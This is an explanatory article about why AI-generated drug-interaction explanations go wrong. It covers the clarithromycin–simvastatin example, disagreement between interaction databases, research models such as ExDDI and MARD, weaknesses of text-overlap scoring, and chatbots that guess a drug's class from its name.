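# Drug-interaction explanations written by AI: why they can be wrong, what disclaimers do, and who should check them

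## Drug interactions, language models and the question of who checks

A drug interaction occurs when one medicine changes the effect of another taken with it. Some interactions are useful, many make no practical difference, and a few can kill. *Similarity and consistency assessment of three major online drug–drug interaction resources* (Kontsioti, Maskell and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier studies that attribute around 1% of all hospital admissions to drug interactions. Many people are exposed to possible interactions, since more than one in three people aged 60 or over in England take at least five medicines at once.

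Doctors and pharmacists look up drug interactions in reference databases. People now also ask language models, which are computer programs that have learned from text to answer in ordinary sentences. A language model can write an interaction explanation in seconds, stating whether two drugs interact, by what mechanism, how seriously, and what to do about it. The explanation may be wrong, and someone then has to notice the error before a patient acts on it. Who that person is, and how likely they are to notice, depends a great deal on where the explanation appears.

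### Two kinds of interaction

Most interactions are either pharmacokinetic or pharmacodynamic, a division set out in *Understanding drug interactions*, guidance from the Specialist Pharmacy Service of Britain's NHS.

In a pharmacokinetic interaction, one drug changes how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down or removes another, so that more or less of it can act. Antacids bind the antibiotic doxycycline in the gut, so less of it reaches the blood; taking the two a few hours apart keeps them from mixing. Anti-inflammatory painkillers reduce blood flow through the kidneys and can slow the removal of methotrexate, a drug for arthritis and some cancers. Breakdown happens mostly in the liver, where a family of enzymes called cytochrome P450 chemically changes many drugs so the body can excrete them. Blocking one of these enzymes raises the levels of the drugs it breaks down, and stimulating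 it lowers them, so a drug that does either can interact with the others.

In a pharmacodynamic interaction, the drugs' effects add up or oppose each other, even though the amount of each drug in the body may not change. Taking two anticoagulants (drugs that hinder clotting) together raises the risk of bleeding. Corticosteroids raise blood sugar and so work against diabetes medicines. Doctors also use such interactions on purpose, as when they combine several drugs to lower blood pressure.

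Some drug pairs interact in both ways. The antidepressant paroxetine blocks an enzyme that converts the painkiller tramadol into its active form, and taking the two together also raises the risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous excess of serotonin activity. An explanation that mentioned only the enzyme would be accurate but would omit the more urgent danger.

### A worked example: clarithromycin with simvastatin

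Clarithromycin is a macrolide antibiotic. Simvastatin is a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug that people often take for years. Someone on long-term simvastatin who catches an infection may be prescribed clarithromycin as well.

The liver enzyme CYP3A4 breaks down simvastatin. Clarithromycin blocks both CYP3A4 and a transporter protein that carries simvastatin into the liver, so the body clears simvastatin more slowly. If the patient keeps taking the same daily dose, the drug builds up. *A population-based analysis of the risk of drug interaction* (Mesgarpour, Gouya and colleagues, 2015) cites studies that found roughly a tenfold rise in total exposure to simvastatin (the area under the curve of blood concentration against time) and a seven- to eightfold rise in its peak concentration.

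High statin levels can damage muscle. This damage, called myopathy, causes pain, tenderness or weakness. In its severe form, rhabdomyolysis, muscle fibres break down and release the protein myoglobin into the blood, where it can injure the kidneys. The risk rises sharply with dose. In trials with 24,747 patients, myopathy was about twenty times as common in people taking 80 mg of simvastatin a day (0.61%) as in those taking 20 mg (about 0.03%), according to the FDA's *ZOCOR (simvastatin) tablets, for oral use*, the US label for one brand of the drug.

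The usual advice is to pause the statin. SPS's *Managing interactions between macrolides and statins* advises stopping simvastatin if clarithromycin is essential and, in most cases, restarting it as soon as the course ends. The enzyme is still partly blocked at that point, but simvastatin takes time to build up again, and patients find it easier to remember to restart it when they finish the antibiotic. In Drug Safety Update's *Simvastatin* (2012), the UK medicines regulator lists the two drugs as contraindicated, meaning that doctors should not combine them.

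Changing the antibiotic or the statin in the question can change the answer. Azithromycin, another macrolide, does not block CYP3A4, and patients can take it with statins. They can also keep taking rosuvastatin or fluvastatin with clarithromycin. For patients on atorvastatin, SPS prefers a different antibiotic, then temporarily stopping the statin, then limiting it to 20 mg a day. The decision table by Malone, Horn and colleagues, *Atorvastatin or Lovastatin or Simvastatin + Clarithromycin*, sets the same limit for atorvastatin but advises against taking clarithromycin with any dose of simvastatin.

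The combination's harm in practice is less settled than its mechanism. *Statin toxicity from macrolide antibiotic coprescription* (Patel, Shariff and colleagues, 2013) compared about 76,000 statin users over 65 in Ontario who received clarithromycin or erythromycin, a macrolide that also blocks CYP3A4, with about 68,000 who received azithromycin. Patients in the first group were about twice as likely to be admitted to hospital with rhabdomyolysis within 30 days, but this amounted to only two extra cases per 10,000 patients. The first group also had 25 more deaths from any cause per 10,000. Nearly three-quarters of the patients took atorvastatin, and clarithromycin raises its level less than simvastatin's, so the figures may understate the risk with simvastatin.

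Mesgarpour and colleagues found no such effect in Austrian insurance records. Clarithromycin users who also took a statin that CYP3A4 breaks down were about twice as likely to die or enter hospital as those who took none, but the difference disappeared (a risk ratio of 1.02) once the researchers adjusted for age, diabetes, heart disease and other antibiotics. This is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because the records did not show whether doctors had told patients to pause the statin, and the study had only 2,317 cases of overlapping treatment, too few to expect even one extra case of rhabdomyolysis at the rate Patel estimated. Patel's comparison is probably the better one, because everyone in it took a statin and received a macrolide. On balance, taking the two drugs together carries a small risk of serious harm, and briefly pausing the statin is an easy way to avoid it.

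### The four parts of an explanation

An interaction explanation makes four separate assertions, and any one of them can be wrong while the other three are right.

| Part | Sound answer for this pair | Error that leaves the rest intact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether | The drugs interact | An opening line denies any important interaction, above a correct account of the enzyme, the danger and the precaution |
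| Why | Clarithromycin blocks CYP3A4 and simvastatin builds up | Both drugs attack muscle directly |
| How serious | Rare muscle breakdown that can be fatal | Mild aches at worst |
| What to do | Pause simvastatin, then restart it | Take the two drugs twelve hours apart |

The denial in the opening line is false reassurance, and a reader who stops there will keep taking both drugs. The wrong mechanism might not harm this patient, since the advice to pause simvastatin still holds, but it would mislead anyone who applied it to other cases. If clarithromycin attacked muscle directly, for example, switching to rosuvastatin would not solve the problem. Spacing the doses is good advice for doxycycline and antacids, which have to meet in the gut to interact, but it fails here because the enzyme stays blocked between doses. Errors can also exaggerate the danger, and a patient who reads that simvastatin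 is deadly may stop taking it permanently and lose its protection against heart attacks.

It follows that a test which scores only the yes-or-no answer would pass three of the four faulty explanations in the table.

### How interaction databases are made, and why they disagree

An explanation can be judged wrong only against a reference, usually an interaction database, which editors compile from published research, manufacturers' product information and regulators' warnings. The British National Formulary (BNF), the standard UK prescribing reference, records for each pair what happens, what to do, how severe the result would be if nobody intervened, and how strong the evidence is, according to Pharmaceutical Press' *How to use drug monographs to safely prescribe drugs in combination* (2026). DDInter, a free academic database, draws on research papers and medication guides, and clinical pharmacists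 reviewed its entries. According to Database Commons, a catalogue of biological databases, DDInter's second version holds 302,516 interaction records for 2,310 drugs but only 8,398 distinct descriptions, so on average about 36 pairs share each description.

These references overlap little. Kontsioti and colleagues compared the whole BNF with Thesaurus, the French regulator's list, and Micromedex, a commercial US product. Of 121,351 interacting drug pairs, 78% appeared in only one of the three sources and under 6% appeared in all three. This is partly because the sources cover different drugs, but even among ingredients common to all three, only 16% of pairs appeared in every source. Pairs rated critical were more likely to appear in several sources.

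Databases also disagree about how severe an interaction is. Shareef, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) ran 130 real prescriptions through Micromedex, Lexicomp and Drugs.com in *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy*. Micromedex rated the combination of amiodarone, a heart drug, and clopidogrel, which prevents clots, as "major" and advised avoiding it. Lexicomp rated it "minor" and advised no action, while Drugs.com rated it "moderate" and advised monitoring. In *Screening for severe drug-drug interactions in patients with multiple sclerosis*, one database rated 37.4% of its interactions severe, compared with 0.9% for another.

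Much of this disagreement comes from the rating scales. The BNF's editors grade the likely outcome of an interaction if nothing is done about it, whereas the French levels are closer to instructions, from "contraindicated" down to "take into consideration". A Swiss comparison, *Drug-drug interactions with oral anticoagulants*, had to reconcile scales of four, five and six levels. Editors also judge weak evidence differently, and Kontsioti and colleagues suggest that commercial publishers may include doubtful interactions to protect themselves from legal claims. A model's severity rating can therefore match one respected reference and contradict another.

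The absence of an entry is even harder to interpret. DDInter's 2,310 drugs could form about 2.7 million pairs, and almost nine in ten of those have no record. Many of these pairs are surely harmless, but nobody has checked others. DDInter carries a warning that it omits some approved drugs and that the interactions of some others have never been identified. The BNF's editors leave out interactions they do not consider clinically important, and they do not try to list every pair of drugs with similar side effects. Entries can also lag behind the literature. Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center used patient records to confirm nine severe interactions that journals had already reported but that were missing from DrugBank, a database of more than 1.3 million interactions. One was between methadone and the antibiotic ciprofloxacin, a combination that may dangerously suppress breathing.

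In the rating scales reproduced in *Retrospective cohort observation on psychotropic drug-drug interaction and identification utility*, Lexicomp has a grade for "no known interaction", while Drugs.com has one for pairs on which it holds no information. Neither grade means that two drugs have been found safe together, though a patient could easily read both that way.

### What a language model does, and for whom

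A language model learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it answers a question by repeatedly adding a likely next piece of text. The likely continuation is often true, because the training text contains a good deal of sound pharmacology. But the basic procedure does not check the finished sentence against a reference, so the model can fluently state something false as fact, which researchers call a hallucination. Developers can add a step called retrieval, in which software looks up documents or database entries and gives them to the model before it answers.

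The same technique serves different users. In *ExDDI*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) trained models to read the chemical structures of two drugs, predict whether they interact and explain the mechanism, so that researchers could judge from their own expertise whether the prediction was plausible. For pairs with no listed interaction, the training text stated that none was known. A mistake wastes laboratory time, provided the text is used only in the laboratory.

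A clinician's tool works inside a prescribing system or a reference app. Its user has training and usually the patient's record, and can consider what SPS asks prescribers to weigh, such as whether the medication history is complete and whether anyone will follow the patient up. But the user is also busy, and the decision may affect a patient the same day. Shareef and colleagues, citing earlier research, report that clinicians typically ignore 90–95% of automatic interaction alerts from older software.

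Anyone can ask a public chatbot about a drug interaction and act on the reply without anyone else checking it. They may forget to mention a herbal remedy, or may not know that kidney disease changes the risk. False reassurance is the most dangerous error here, because someone who is told that two drugs are fine together has no reason to call a pharmacist.

Developers commonly attach three statements to AI-written drug-interaction explanations: the text may be wrong, professionals should judge it, and it is not medical advice. Publishers of conventional references attach similar statements, and Pharmaceutical Press warns that its online drug information is unsuitable for patients. Each statement rests on an assumption that evidence can test. A warning of possible error protects readers only if it changes what they do, and a warning that appears on every answer does not help them identify the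 wrong ones. Professional judgement helps only if a professional sees the explanation in time and recognises the mistake. A patient who takes simvastatin and clarithromycin together after reading, wrongly, that the combination is safe has relied on the text as advice, even if a disclaimer says it is not medical advice.

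## How models trained to explain interactions work and where they fail

ExDDI was the first system designed to explain drug interactions as well as predict them. Sun and colleagues gave it only the chemical structures of the two drugs, because little else may be known about a new medicine. Most of its errors come from choices about training text and scoring, which are easy to follow in a small system. Several of them persist in models from 2026.

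### From two molecules to a paragraph

The input is a line of text containing two SMILES strings. SMILES notation spells out a molecule's atoms and bonds in ordinary characters. Ethanol, for example, is CCO, which represents two carbon atoms and an oxygen, with the hydrogens left implicit. The input omits the drugs' names, and Sun and colleagues replaced them with "DRUG1" and "DRUG2" in the training explanations, so the model had to work from structure.

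The model is a version of MolT5 with 220 million parameters (adjustable numbers), very small by current standards. Its developers had already trained it to translate between molecules and written descriptions. An encoder turns the SMILES strings into lists of numbers, and a decoder produces text from those numbers piece by piece. Sun and colleagues trained it further on interaction records. For a pair of drugs with a recorded interaction, they trained it to produce the word "positive" followed by the explanation from DDInter or, in separate runs, the much shorter one from DrugBank. For a pair with no record, they trained it to produce "negative" followed by a stock text.

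Training reduces a quantity known as the generation loss. For one explanation it is

L_gen = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is the pair of molecules, yₜ is the next piece of the reference text, and p is the probability the model assigns to that piece, given everything before it. A piece with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. The formula treats every piece alike, so it penalises a wrong "increase" exactly as it penalises a wrong "may". It rewards resemblance to the reference text, and truth only to the extent that the two coincide.

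This plain version is one of three that Sun and colleagues trained. The joint version adds a classifier to the same encoder. The classifier takes every vector hᵢ that the encoder made from one drug and every vector hⱼ from the other, computes hᵢMhⱼᵀ using a learned 768-by-768 grid of weights M, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the drugs interact. Its own loss, L_pred, grows as that probability moves away from the correct answer, and training minimises the sum:

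L = L_gen + L_pred

Both tasks therefore shape the encoder, but the sum does not force the decoder's text to agree with the classifier's prediction. The staged version imposes agreement by running the classifier first and making the decoder begin its text with the classifier's "positive" or "negative".

Sun and colleagues also built a retrieval version that needs no training. It describes each drug by a fingerprint, a list of ones and zeros showing which of a fixed set of chemical fragments the molecule contains. The similarity of two drugs is the number of fragments they share divided by the number found in either, so two drugs that share 40 fragments out of 50 score 0.8. For each of the two drugs in the question, the program finds the 50 most similar drugs in the training data, which gives 2,500 candidate pairs. It scores each pair by multiplying the two similarities, discards pairs not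 in the training data, and copies the label and explanation of the highest-scoring pair left.

### The fall as drugs become unfamiliar

In every test, about half the drug pairs had a recorded interaction and half did not. The tests differed in whether the drugs had appeared in the training data. The table gives results for the versions that used DDInter's explanations. BLEU measures, from 0 to 1, how closely a text's wording matches a reference. The last row is calculated from the accuracy and sensitivity above it.

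| | Both drugs seen in training | One unseen | Both unseen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLEU, plain version | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| BLEU, retrieval version | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Accuracy, staged version | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Sensitivity, staged version | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Share of "no known interaction" answers that are wrong | 2% | 18% | 32% |

The scores in the first column are less impressive than they look, because each drug in that test appeared in about 230 training pairs on average. A model trained on simvastatin paired with many drugs that block CYP3A4 only needs to put the next such drug in the same group and reproduce the paragraph DDInter uses for all of them. When both drugs were unseen, the trained model did no better than the program that copies its nearest neighbour, so very little of what it had learned carried over to new molecules.

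A model that reads chemical structures is most useful for a new drug with no interaction history, since databases often already cover interactions between established drugs. For such new drugs, ExDDI missed more than a third of recorded interactions.

Sun and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5, a general model from OpenAI, by giving it the molecule strings and the five most similar known pairs with their labels. When the other models had been trained on both drugs, GPT-3.5 was right about 25% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Copying the label of the most similar pair, which was one of the five examples, would have given the correct answer 85% of the time. A score so far below chance suggests a systematic fault in the model's answers or in the set-up, which the paper does not explain. The score is also poor evidence of GPT-3.5's knowledge of pharmacology, because the test used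 molecule strings and people normally ask chatbots about drugs by name.

### Correct predictions with the wrong reasons

Sun and colleagues read the explanations for 20 pairs in each setting and compared them with DDInter's. With familiar drugs, the staged version flagged all twelve interactions, and eleven of its explanations matched DDInter's. With one unseen drug, it flagged six of eight, and two explanations matched. With two unseen drugs, it flagged five of nine. One of those five explanations matched, one was partly relevant, and three were unrelated to DDInter's.

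A yes-or-no test would have counted all five pairs as successes. Five pairs are far too few to give a reliable rate, and the plain version did better on them, with three matches. But the individual cases show how an explanation can be wrong even when the label is correct.

DDInter lists diazoxide and ertugliflozin as interacting because both lower blood pressure, so a patient taking the two may become dizzy or faint. Diazoxide widens blood vessels. Ertugliflozin, a diabetes drug, makes the kidneys pass more glucose and sodium into the urine, which draws water out of the body. Neither drug was in the joint version's training data. It correctly labelled the pair as interacting, but its explanation was about blood sugar, which diazoxide also raises. The explanation listed two dozen drugs and drug classes, including diazoxide, that can weaken diabetes treatment.

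Sun and colleagues marked this passage as irrelevant, which is a little harsh because diazoxide does raise blood sugar and a prescriber would want to know that. But someone who relied on the passage would watch their glucose and not be warned about fainting.

Artesunate and dabrafenib show a different failure. Artesunate treats severe malaria, dabrafenib treats melanoma and some other cancers, and DDInter has no record of an interaction between them. The staged version labelled the pair as interacting. Its explanation was that drugs which block CYP3A4 may raise the levels of artesunate "and lumefantrine", another malaria drug that was not part of the question. Manufacturers combine lumefantrine in one tablet with artemether, a close chemical relative of artesunate, so the model probably matched artesunate's structure to artemether's and reproduced text about the tablet. A missing record doesn't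 rule out an interaction between artesunate and dabrafenib, but the explanation never mentions dabrafenib and so gives no reason to think there is one.

Even the explanations that Sun and colleagues counted as partly relevant can be badly wrong. Retapamulin is an antibiotic for use on the skin. According to DDInter, the cancer drug imatinib may raise retapamulin's level, but the dose doesn't need to change because so little retapamulin reaches the blood. The plain version named the right enzyme but reversed the roles, saying that retapamulin tablets raise the levels of other drugs. It supported this claim with exact percentages for the sedative midazolam, apparently from some other drug's entry. It also got the form of the medicine and the practical conclusion wrong.

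### How the training text teaches false reassurance

Interaction databases contain explanations only for drugs that interact, so Sun and colleagues had to write the target text for pairs with no recorded interaction. It consisted of a short description of each drug followed by the sentence "There were no known direct interactions reported between them." About half of all the training examples ended with this sentence.

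As a remark about the database, the sentence was true of those pairs, but it misleads when a model attaches it to a new pair. A reader will take it as information about the drugs, although for a recently approved drug it would be true of almost any combination, because nobody has had time to report anything. The training data also contained no examples ending "nobody has studied this pair", so the model could only produce a warning or a denial and had no way to indicate that the answer was unknown.

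The same problem affects most systems in this field. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) also drew the negative examples in *ColdDDI*, a benchmark for unseen drugs, from pairs with no recorded interaction, and they state that nobody has verified those pairs as harmless. The scoring can therefore penalize a model for finding a real interaction that the database lacks and reward it for denying that interaction.

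Lofexidine, which eases opioid withdrawal, and relugolix, a hormone treatment for advanced prostate cancer, can both lengthen the QT interval, a stage of the heartbeat. Together they may raise the risk of a dangerous heart rhythm and sudden death. The plain version, which was trained on only one of the two drugs, gave an accurate description of relugolix that would have convinced a reader who knew only that drug. But it described lofexidine as a treatment for liver flukes and ended with the stock sentence that no interactions were known.

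The staged version makes such errors more coherent and therefore harder to spot. When its classifier returns "negative", the decoder has to start from that result and tends to generate a reassuring paragraph to match.

GPT-3.5 was not trained on the stock sentence, but it also generated explanations that denied an interaction. Its output for diazoxide and ertugliflozin stated that they were unlikely to interact because their structures were quite different. This reasoning is wrong because drugs with different structures can both lower a patient's blood pressure. The prompt may have encouraged the error, since Sun and colleagues had told the model to consider how similar the query molecules were to those in the examples.

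### Why text-overlap scores miss a reversed meaning

BLEU compares the short word sequences in a model's text with those in a reference. In its usual form it is

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where p₁ is the share of the model's single words that also occur in the reference, p₂ the share of its two-word sequences, and so on up to four, and B is a penalty for texts shorter than the reference. Suppose the reference is this 20-word sentence:

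"Clarithromycin can increase the amount of simvastatin in the blood because it changes how quickly the liver breaks simvastatin down."

If a model produces the same sentence with "decrease" in place of "increase", 19 of its 20 words still match, as do 17 of the 19 two-word sequences, 15 of the 18 three-word sequences and 14 of the 17 four-word sequences. The sentence scores (0.950 × 0.895 × 0.833 × 0.824)^(1/4), or 0.87, even though it might lead a doctor to raise the dose of simvastatin. The same swap near the middle of a 60-word explanation would leave a score of 0.96.

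A correct answer could also read, "Simvastatin builds up when patients also take clarithromycin, since the liver clears it more slowly." This answer shares no four-word sequence with the reference, so p₄ and the score are both zero. ROUGE, another overlap score that Sun and colleagues report, has a similar weakness.

*PKAG-DDI* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), which describes a later explanation model, includes an example of such a reversal for ethinylestradiol, the oestrogen in many contraceptive pills, and glycerol phenylbutyrate. According to DDInter, phenylbutyrate speeds up CYP3A4 and so lowers the levels of drugs that the enzyme breaks down. The model's text also described lower levels, but gave the cause as inhibition of CYP3A4, which would raise them. In another example, about the thyroid hormone levothyroxine and the cancer drug testolactone, the model described the right danger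 but attributed it to exemestane, a drug that was not in the pair.

Overlap scores can also penalise an explanation for following a different reference from the one used for scoring. Wang and colleagues compare two database entries on the interaction between the antidepressant mirtazapine and the cancer drug ivosidenib. The DDInter entry describes a dangerous heart rhythm, while the DrugBank entry describes ivosidenib speeding up the breakdown of mirtazapine. Both may be true, but a model that learned one would score badly against the other.

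A better test would extract the mechanism from the text and compare it with the record. Sun and colleagues did something close to this when they sorted the generated explanations into interaction types. They calculated F1, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms, and averaged it across types, giving rare types the same weight as common ones. The plain version's average fell from 0.76 when both drugs were familiar to 0.35 when one was unseen and 0.18 when both were. On this measure the model already does poorly when one drug is new, although it still gets most yes-or-no answers right.

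### LLMDDI and balanced test data

In *LLMs for Drug-Drug Interaction Prediction*, De Vito, Ferrucci and Angelakis (2025) had language models answer only "interaction" or "no interaction", without explaining their answers. The input to their system, LLMDDI, included each drug's name, its SMILES string, the genes it targets and the organisms it acts on. Their most cited result comes from Phi-3.5, a small open model they trained on just 1,000 examples. They report a sensitivity of 0.978 and an accuracy of 0.919 on data from 13 outside sources.

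The reported sensitivity is an average over the 13 datasets, but the reported accuracy matches the paper's tables only if all 43,894 pairs are pooled. Averaged over the datasets, the language model's accuracy is 0.881, lower than the 0.918 for logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method. When the pairs are pooled, the language model is more accurate than logistic regression, which scores about 0.90. The pooled comparison is more informative because one of the datasets contains only four pairs. The result is an achievement for the language model, since the logistic regression learned from almost two million pairs.

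High sensitivity alone doesn't show that a model is accurate. When De Vito and colleagues tested models without extra training, one small Llama model reached a sensitivity of 0.998 by answering "interaction" in almost every case, but its accuracy was 0.50.

The larger difficulty is that half the test pairs interacted and half had no recorded interaction, while only about one in nine of DDInter's possible pairs has a record. When the two groups are equal in size, accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Phi-3.5's accuracy of 0.919 and sensitivity of 0.978 therefore imply a specificity of about 0.86 (2 × 0.919 − 0.978), which means it raised a false alarm for about 14% of the pairs with no record. On this test set, about seven out of eight alarms were correct. The next table shows what the same error rates would mean for 1,000 pairs of which 100 interact.

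| | LLMDDI (Phi-3.5) | ExDDI (staged, both drugs unseen) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interactions flagged | 98 | 64 |
| Interactions missed | 2 | 36 |
| False alarms | 126 | 195 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 44% | 25% |

More than half of LLMDDI's warnings would now be false, and its accuracy would drop to 87%. A program that always answered "no interaction" would be 90% accurate on the same pairs but would miss every interaction.

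A model misses the same share of interactions whatever the mix of interacting and non-interacting pairs, but its denials are more reliable when interactions are rare. In the table, about 5% of ExDDI's denials would be wrong, compared with 32% on balanced data. The right mix for testing also depends on who uses the model, because real prescriptions are not random pairs of drugs. A developer who wants to know how many warnings will be false has to test on the combinations that patients take.

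Random negative pairs may also be too easy. Many of them combine little-studied drugs, so a model could score well by learning which drugs have many records, without learning how the drugs act. De Vito and colleagues removed pairs that were already in their DrugBank data, but they did not report separate results for drugs absent from training. A new pair of well-known drugs is the easiest case for any of these systems, and the prompt included the drugs' names.

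### What newer models have improved

One way to help a model explain interactions between unfamiliar drugs is to give it pharmacological information along with the molecules. Wang and colleagues added a component that picks each drug's likely functions from a fixed list, such as "CYP3A4 substrate" (a drug that the enzyme breaks down), and passes them to the language model. On the second version of DDInter, the model's BLEU score still fell from 0.92 on a random split of the pairs to 0.39 when both drugs were unseen, and to 0.16 when their basic molecular frameworks were also new. When the model was given the correct functions, the two lower scores rose to 0.52 and 0.33. Better information about the drugs would therefore help, but would not raise performance on unfamiliar drugs to the level of the random split.

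Liang and colleagues tested eight conventional methods and 13 language models on DrugBank data. Every method they tested on the full set of drugs did worse when both drugs were new. A one-billion-parameter language model they trained for the task found 89–93% of interactions between new drugs when the data listed an enzyme, transporter or target that linked the two, but only 40–62% when it listed no such link. Two-thirds of the recorded interactions in the benchmark have no listed link.

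The researchers also checked whether the models used the information they were given. When they hid the names of the shared enzymes and targets, the trained language model performed worse on linked pairs, as it should. Several other systems had the same facts, but changing those facts barely affected their results. For pairs with no link, hiding the drugs' names lowered the language model's performance more than hiding the biological facts did. A correct "yes" for such a pair may therefore rest on associations with a drug's name, even if an accompanying explanation gives a mechanism.

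*MARD* (Riyazat, Lelo and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to make explanations checkable. Its model receives DrugBank's facts about each drug and up to five similar drug pairs whose interactions are known. It produces three to eight reasoning steps, each citing some of those facts, and then a final answer that states the type of interaction and its direction, meaning which drug acts on which. Software can check every citation and the direction. To teach direction, Riyazat and colleagues trained the model on each pair in both orders and on wrong responses that differed from the correct one only in the final answer, some with the direction reversed.

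Invented citations almost disappeared, with only 23 of 73,509 citations lacking support in the input, all of them DrugBank identifiers that the database had retired. Yet in 34–56% of drug pairs, depending on the test, the reasoning steps disagreed with the final answer. Riyazat and colleagues take this as a sign that the steps were not made up to fit the answer. They may be right, but the disagreement is a problem for the pharmacist or physician whose review they require, because a reviewer who finds the steps sound could be approving reasoning that supports a different answer. Reversing the order of the two drugs also changed some part of the answer in about a fifth of pairs.

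MARD's scores fell less than its rivals' when drugs were new, but they were not always the highest. Its F1 score, which weights seven families of interaction equally, fell from 0.58 to 0.49 when no test drug had appeared in training. The score of a simple neural network that outputs only the family fell much further, from 0.88 to 0.54, but was still higher than MARD's. On a separate test of new pairings, MARD led by 0.54 to 0.40. On unfamiliar cases, it also scored higher than GPT-4o and about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.6. Stronger general models have appeared since, so the comparison does not show what the best current ones can do. MARD also depends heavily on its similar pairs. When Riyazat and colleagues removed them, its score on familiar data dropped from 0.53 to 0.18.

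*DDIAgents* (Shen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among several copies of a language model. A conventional model first narrows the possible interaction types to a shortlist. A planner assigns the copies roles, initially pharmacist, pharmacokineticist and pharmacologist, and gives each the evidence that suits its role. Another copy combines their analyses or requests a further round with different specialists. Shen and colleagues classed drugs as new by approval date, which is closer to real use than a random split. The system picked the right type out of 86 for 56% of pairs with one new drug and 38% of pairs with two, compared with 9% and 7% for a single language model.

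DDIAgents' explanations have been tested less rigorously than its predictions. Shen and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare them with a rival system's, and it preferred DDIAgents' explanations 69% of the time on the DrugBank pairs. But GPT-4o judged qualities such as thoroughness and diversity, which a fluent explanation can have even when it describes the wrong mechanism. For one pair, the lung drug pirfenidone and the multiple sclerosis drug teriflunomide, the researchers searched the literature and found support for the system's warning about liver damage. They report no comparable check by pharmacists across the whole test set, so it is unknown how often a correct prediction comes with a correct reason.

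## Why general chatbots get drug questions wrong

ExDDI and its successors learned about interactions mainly from databases. A general chatbot learns from websites, books, papers and forums, and then from people's ratings of its answers. Its training text contains far more pharmacology than theirs, and it can discuss simvastatin by name. Some of its errors come from missing knowledge. Others occur even though the model gives the right fact when asked directly, so training it on more text about drugs would not necessarily prevent them.

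### Guessing from a drug's name

Under the World Health Organization's naming system, many related drugs share an ending, such as -cillin for penicillin antibiotics. A model that learns to predict text therefore learns that words like "infection" tend to follow a name ending in -cillin. Its training text also includes facts about common drugs but may include very little about rare ones. The model is still likely to describe a rare drug fluently, because the ending gives it enough to go on.

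Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, tested ten models with invented drugs. Some names, such as "dimicillin", joined a meaningless stem to a real drug ending. Control words, such as "dimiglimto", had no drug-like ending. One task asked what the drug was and offered four answers: the class that the ending suggests, two unrelated classes, and "non-existent drug". Another used questions a patient might ask, such as whether the drug works for a particular condition. In both tasks, the models treated names with a real ending as medicines more often than they did the control words. Larger models also made this mistake, and in the multiple-choice task they chose the class suggested by the ending more often than small ones did. Two models with extra medical training, Meditron and HuatuoGPT, did worst on the patient-style questions and often accepted the control words too.

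The researchers then estimated how much of a model's response to a real drug comes from its ending:

ending's share = (p_ending − p_nonsense) / (p_real − p_nonsense)

Each p is the probability the model gives to the correct class when the name is ampicillin (p_real), dimicillin (p_ending) or dimiglimto (p_nonsense). If these were 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the ending would account for (0.8 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1), or about 88%, of the model's apparent knowledge of ampicillin. Mo and colleagues averaged this over ten invented variants of each name.

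*When a model reads a drug's class from its name—not its knowledge* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, applied the method to 653 drugs using Olmo 3, a small Ai2 model whose training text is public. In the multiple-choice task, Olmo relied mainly on the ending of the name for 120 drugs and on the full name for 115. For another 384, it responded to the real name in barely a different way than to nonsense, and it ranked the right definition first only 24% of the time, about what guessing among four answers would give. Olmo relied more on the ending when a drug was rarer in its training text, but the correlation was weak (−0.21 in the multiple-choice task), and the patient-style questions showed no significant link. A large commercial model probably recognises many more drugs than Olmo, but the method needs a model's internal probabilities, which the companies that sell the leading models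 seldom provide.

Guessing a drug's class from the ending of its name is often harmless because the endings are reliable, but interactions frequently depend on differences within a class. Simvastatin and rosuvastatin share an ending, as do clarithromycin and azithromycin. A model that worked from the endings would treat all four statin–antibiotic combinations alike, although only simvastatin with clarithromycin requires the patient to pause the statin. Mo and colleagues found mix-ups of this kind in Olmo's answers. Olmo described the mechanism of naphazoline, a decongestant, as that of antazoline, an antihistamine, and attributed trial results from other drugs ending in -ciclib to the experimental cancer drug seliciclib.

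A chatbot's explanation rarely shows that its answer is a guess. For 70 invented drug names, Meditron chose the drug class suggested by the name's ending 42 times, but only two of those explanations mentioned the ending. Most answers that accepted an invented drug as real expressed no uncertainty.

Gaps in a chatbot's knowledge also cause errors when a question calls for a complete list. In the summer of 2025, Henry, Xu and colleagues, in *Large language models management of medications*, asked OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o to list every form and strength that US pharmacies stock for each of 290 drugs. Its list was complete and correct for 138 drugs, or 48% (the paper's abstract gives 49%). In total, it left out 358 real products and invented 330. It averaged 0.8 errors per drug for drugs with fewer than five products, and 6.1 for those with more than ten.

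When the same researchers had GPT-4o write medication orders for 38 drugs, six of the orders contained drug errors. One called for a 150 mg immediate-release tablet of bupropion, an antidepressant, twice a day. Nobody makes an immediate-release tablet in that strength. The order combined the immediate-release form with the strength and schedule of the sustained-release tablet.

### Brand names and generic names

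A medicine's generic and brand names tend to appear in different kinds of text. For example, researchers usually write "acetaminophen" ("paracetamol" in Britain), while American patients often write "Tylenol". A model may therefore fail to apply a fact it learned under one name when a question uses the other.

In *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024) swapped brand and generic drug names in medical exam questions and found that the models were fragile to the change. The correct answers stayed the same, so any change in score came from the names alone.

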